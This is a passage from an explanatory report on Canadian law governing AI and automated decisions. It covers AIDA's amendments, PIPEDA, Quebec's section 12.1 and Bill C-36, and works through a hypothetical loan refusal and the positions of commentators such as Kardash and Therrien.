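Business groups focused on how broad the new classes were and on consistency with other countries. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) Amendment Feedback* (2024) called alignment with international definitions critical. An industry submission of 1 March 2024, available as Canada Commons' *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024), objected to using the word "services" to define a high-impact class. Todd Bailey, a committee witness, considered the list a good start but its definitions "a little bit broad", according to openparliament.ca.

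The objection to "services" has some force. Read literally, the class could include software that decides which restaurant customers get a table first. ISED answered that low-risk uses would need only minimal safeguards, and regulations could have set different rules for different categories of system. But the software's supplier would still have needed an impact assessment, a manual and records unless the regulations reduced those duties.

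The researcher Christelle Tessono made the opposite criticism of the classes. She told the committee that European law identified some uses of AI as unacceptable, such as social scoring, while the amendments lacked that detail, according to openparliament.ca. She considered the European thresholds stronger. The amendments brought AIDA closer to European law on when duties began and who was responsible for a modified system, but they banned no specific uses.

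CIPPIC and Sookman also objected to the Commissioner's lack of independence from ISED, which promotes the AI industry as part of its economic role. The amendments gave the Commissioner their own investigative powers and let them refuse a minister's request for an audit if there were no reasonable grounds for one. But the Commissioner would have remained a senior department official chosen by the minister.

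## AI compliance under privacy law, before and after the bill died

Canada has no general AI statute, so a company that uses AI on personal information has to follow the same privacy laws as any other company that holds it. For most businesses that means PIPEDA. In Quebec it usually means the province's private-sector privacy act, which Law 25 amended to add rules on automated decisions.

Samir Chhabra, a director general at ISED, used the example of deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of a person, to explain PIPEDA's role to a Senate committee on 5 May 2026. He said that if a deepfake uses someone's personal information, PIPEDA applies, including its rules on consent and appropriate purposes.

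### What PIPEDA requires

PIPEDA does not mention AI or automated decisions. CIPPIC wrote in *Bill C-36* (2026) that Parliament had not designed the act for AI, automated decisions, inferred data or large-scale profiling. Three of PIPEDA's general rules matter most for AI.

The first is accountability. An organization must name someone responsible for compliance, adopt privacy policies and practices, and use contracts or other means to protect information it passes to a contractor. A lender therefore remains responsible for its applicants' data when an outside supplier runs its scoring tool.

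Consent is valid only if the person could reasonably be expected to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to. An applicant who lets a lender assess her finances has not necessarily agreed to let it train its tool on her application. The lender also cannot refuse to deal with her because she withholds information it does not need.

The rule on appropriate purposes applies even when a person consents. According to Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026), courts have developed a four-part test for it, which a later privacy bill, C-36, would largely write into law. The test asks whether the organization has a legitimate need, whether the practice meets that need effectively, whether a less intrusive method would work at comparable cost, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefit. A lender could easily justify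 using an applicant's income and debts, but would have more trouble justifying the use of her location history, even if it made the lender's predictions slightly more accurate.

### Automated decisions in Quebec and under the CPPA

Section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector act, which took effect in September 2023, covers decisions based exclusively on automated processing of personal information. The company must tell the person that the decision was automated, no later than when it gives them the result. If they ask, it must also tell them what personal information it used, the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and that they can have errors corrected. The company must also give them a chance to present their views to an employee who can review the decision.

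The CPPA would have covered more decisions, including those in which technology only assisted a human, but would have given people fewer rights. A person could have asked for an explanation. Companies would have had to publish a general account of their automated systems, but not to tell people individually that they had used one.

A witness on Bill C-27 objected that people whose credit card applications are refused are not told that the decision may have been automated, and said the bill should have required companies to inform them, according to openparliament.ca. This is a strong objection, because people are unlikely to request an explanation of an automated decision they do not know about.

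According to openparliament.ca, a committee member also said that Bill C-27, unlike Quebec's law, gave people no way to oppose the use of an automated system or have its decision reviewed. The member was right about review but overstated the right to oppose in Quebec's law, which lets people challenge a decision after it is made but does not let them insist that a human make it.

### A refused loan

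Suppose a finance company uses a tool to score loan applications. The tool refuses one applicant because of her income, her debts and the average default rate in her postal code, and no employee looks at her file. The company is not federally regulated, so PIPEDA applies if it operates in Ontario and the provincial act applies in Quebec. A bank would generally follow PIPEDA in both provinces.

| Question | PIPEDA | Quebec's act | CPPA (never in force) |
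|---|---|---|---|
| Must the lender tell her that the decision was automated? | No specific duty | Yes, by the time it refuses the loan | No, but it must publish a general account of its systems |
| What can she ask for? | Her information, how the lender used it, and corrections | The same, plus the reasons and main factors | The same as PIPEDA, plus the main factors and the source of the information |
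| Can she ask an employee to review the decision? | No specific right | Yes | No explicit right |
| What if an employee makes the final decision with the tool's help? | The same rules apply | Section 12.1 does not apply | The same rules apply |
| What must the lender have on file? | Its purposes and policies, and the information it used, for long enough that she can ask for it | Governance policies, a privacy impact assessment for a newly acquired system, and the information it used, for at least a year | A privacy management program and a record of its purposes |

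In Ontario, the applicant could ask to see her score, although PIPEDA lets the lender withhold anything that would reveal confidential commercial information. She might never learn that her postal code counted against her. In Quebec, she could find this out and argue to an employee of the lender that it was a poor measure of her own ability to repay. The employee would have to be in a position to review the decision but would not have to change it.

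As the fourth row shows, a lender could try to avoid section 12.1 of Quebec's law by having an employee approve every refusal. A regulator might decide that a purely formal approval did not count, but the lender could argue that it did. The CPPA's broader definition would have prevented that argument.

### Kardash's advice on governing AI

Kardash has discussed AI and data governance with experts on AccessPrivacy calls, but the published summaries list the topics and do not record any recommendations of his own.

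On 28 September 2022, Kardash spoke with Eric Meslin, a bioethicist and the president of the Council of Canadian Academies. According to Osler's *Data Ethics And Personal Information Processing (webinar)* (2022), they discussed the changing distinction between "harm" and "impact", the three pillars of an ethical impact assessment, and what an organization needs before its staff can talk frankly about ethical questions. Osler credits the advice on responsible data processing to Meslin.

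In June 2025, Kardash's guest was Bojana Bellamy, president of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a privacy and data policy think tank. They discussed the governance of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), the effect of the United States trade war on data policy, and a global trend towards deregulation. Osler's *AccessPrivacy Monthly Call* (2025) does not report what either of them recommended.

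His testimony to Parliament is more specific. It concerned personal data in general, and some of it consisted of proposals for legislation, but a company developing an AI system could take four steps from it:

1. Take responsibility for personal information for as long as the company holds it, and design a compliance program to suit its own operations (May 2017, for IAB Canada).
2. Alter the data to make people harder to identify, and add administrative, security and physical controls (October 2023, discussing the Telus case).
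3. Assess the risk of identification in the setting where people will actually use the data (October 2023, for CANON).
4. Before disclosing de-identified data without consent for a socially beneficial purpose, notify the Privacy Commissioner and bind the recipient by contract (October 2023, for CANON).

These steps would help protect the applicants whose records the finance company used to build its tool. They would do much less for the woman whose loan it refused, since none of them involves testing for bias, explaining a decision or having a person review it. The 2026 Osler guide, written by a team, includes fuller duties that cover explanation and review, but it presents them as a summary of a bill.

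### Therrien's objection

Therrien did not think companies' own accountability was enough, and wanted proactive audits and significant penalties.

The loan example supports his position on audits. Suppose the tool also approves far fewer applicants from the refused applicant's neighbourhood than from another where people's finances are similar. An explanation tells her which factors affected her result, but she could not detect the pattern without other people's results, which the lender holds. An auditor could compare them. Human rights law prohibits discrimination in lending, but someone has to detect the discrimination before the law can be enforced.

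Kardash's approach has an advantage here too, because the company is in the best position to test its tool before anyone is refused a loan. Whether it does so depends largely on its incentives, and PIPEDA provides weak ones. The Privacy Commissioner cannot fine a company, and can audit one only with reasonable grounds to believe it has broken the rules. Quebec's regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, on a company that fails to tell people about an automated decision or to hear their views on it.

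By 2023 Kardash and Therrien were closer on penalties, and their main disagreement there was over the tribunal. Before the committee, Kardash did not answer Therrien's doubts about relying on complaints.

### After the bill died

Kardash has made no known public statement on the death of Bill C-27 or on what should replace it. His call with Bellamy, five months after the bill died, covered international legislative reform, but Osler's summary includes no opinion from him on Canada's next step.

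The government did not revive AIDA. Chhabra told the senators that Canada's approach was becoming more like that of the United Kingdom, which adapts existing laws in each sector. The European Union has one general AI law. Chhabra left open the possibility of a general law to fill gaps.

On 4 June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney and Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, launched a national strategy called "AI for All". It aims to raise the share of Canadian businesses using AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034. Solomon told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 15 June that the strategy would also double the budget of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The Conservative member Raquel Dancho said the institute's share was $50 million of the $2.3 billion committed, or about 2%.

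At the same meeting, the Bloc member Gabriel Ste-Marie said the strategy contained nothing on oversight and asked whether Solomon would introduce an AI bill like the third part of Bill C-27. Solomon did not say yes or no. He listed the strategy's targets and later pointed to Bill C-34, an online safety bill that would place duties on social media platforms and AI chatbots, and to the privacy bill he had tabled that day. He also mentioned an existing voluntary code for AI.

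### Bill C-36

Bill C-36 would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The Government of Canada (2026) called the bill a key element of the AI strategy. It largely repeats the CPPA, with some significant changes and no accompanying AI act.

Bill C-36 was awaiting second-reading debate in August 2026, according to the official record, Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). On 19 September its fate still depended on the fall session, Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026) reports. Law professor Michael Geist estimates that even if the bill passes, it will not take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). PIPEDA could therefore govern companies' use of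 AI for several more years.

**Anonymized data.** The new definition requires "no reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances" of identifying a person, which is the test Kardash asked for in 2023. Like the committee's 2024 compromise, it omits any reference to best practices and keeps the words "irreversibly and permanently". Osler says the change aligns the term with the standard in other Canadian laws, although Quebec also sets criteria by regulation.

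The bill drops the CPPA's exception for disclosing de-identified data for socially beneficial purposes, which Kardash had supported with added safeguards. It keeps its exception for internal research, analysis and development, which Osler thinks companies could interpret to cover machine learning. Under that interpretation, the finance company could train its tool on old applications without new consent if it de-identified them first.

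A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would take over private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner. The cabinet would choose its three to five members. One member would investigate companies and issue penalties. Other members, rather than a separate tribunal, would hear any challenge, and the company or the complainant could then appeal to the Federal Court.

The bill gives companies a review by people within the same commission who did not investigate the case, rather than by the separate tribunal Kardash had wanted. This is closer to Therrien's view that one body can do both jobs if it keeps them apart. But the new commission would lack the present Commissioner's independence, because it would report through a minister and have to consider economic growth and innovation when using its powers. The campaign group OpenMedia objects in *Fix Bill C-36* that this would put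 privacy enforcement under the minister whose job includes attracting foreign AI investment.

The maximum penalties would be the same as under the CPPA, at 3% of global revenue or $10 million for an administrative penalty and 5% or $25 million for a court fine. The commission would have to consider a company's ability to pay and any financial benefit it gained from the violation. It could not impose an administrative penalty if the company was complying with an approved certification program at the time.

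The commission could ask to see any company's privacy management program without suspecting a violation, which would provide some of the proactive oversight Therrien wanted. But the investigating commissioner could not use the review's findings to start an audit or a complaint unless the company had willfully ignored recommended corrections. If the finance company's documents suggested that its tool was biased, the first response would have to be guidance or a recommendation. This protection might encourage companies to be open with the commission, but it would also limit what the review could achieve.

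**Political parties.** The bill still contains no comprehensive privacy rules for federal parties, an omission that Kardash had criticized in 2023.

**Automated decisions.** The bill keeps the CPPA's broad definition, so it would cover the finance company's tool even if an employee made the final decision. The duties apply when a prediction, recommendation or decision could have "a legal or similarly significant effect", a phrase that resembles the wording of European law. Sookman quotes the UK regulator's explanation that a similarly significant effect is one with an equivalent impact on a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices. A loan refusal would very probably qualify, because the European regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

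The applicant could ask for a plain-language explanation and, unlike under the CPPA, could present her case in writing to an employee able to review the decision. She would have no express right to object to the use of the tool. The lender would have to publish a general account of its automated systems, but the bill does not appear to require it to tell her individually that it had used one. The problem the witness described in the debate over Bill C-27 would therefore remain.

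Enforcement would also be uneven. The lender could face an administrative penalty for failing to publish information about its systems, but Osler's guide does not list the explanation and review provisions among those that carry one. If the lender refused to explain its decision, the commission could order it to do so, and knowingly defying the order would be an offence. In Quebec, the regulator can penalize a company directly for failing to give someone the chance to respond.

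Bill C-36 also regulates AI developers much less than AIDA would have. If the developer of the loan tool processed applications on the lender's behalf, its direct duties would be to protect the data and report security breaches to the lender. If it only sold the software and never handled applicants' information, it would have no duties to them under the bill. Neither the lender nor the developer would have AIDA's specific duty to reduce the risk of biased output.

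Kardash is listed first among the 18 contributors to Osler's guide, which the firm published on 29 June 2026. Éloïse Gratton, another contributor, testified beside him in 2023 as a partner at a different firm and now co-chairs Osler's privacy practice with him. The guide contains a few judgements, such as that the new wording of the legitimate interests exception may give organizations somewhat more flexibility. None is attributed to Kardash, and there is no known comment on the bill in his name alone.
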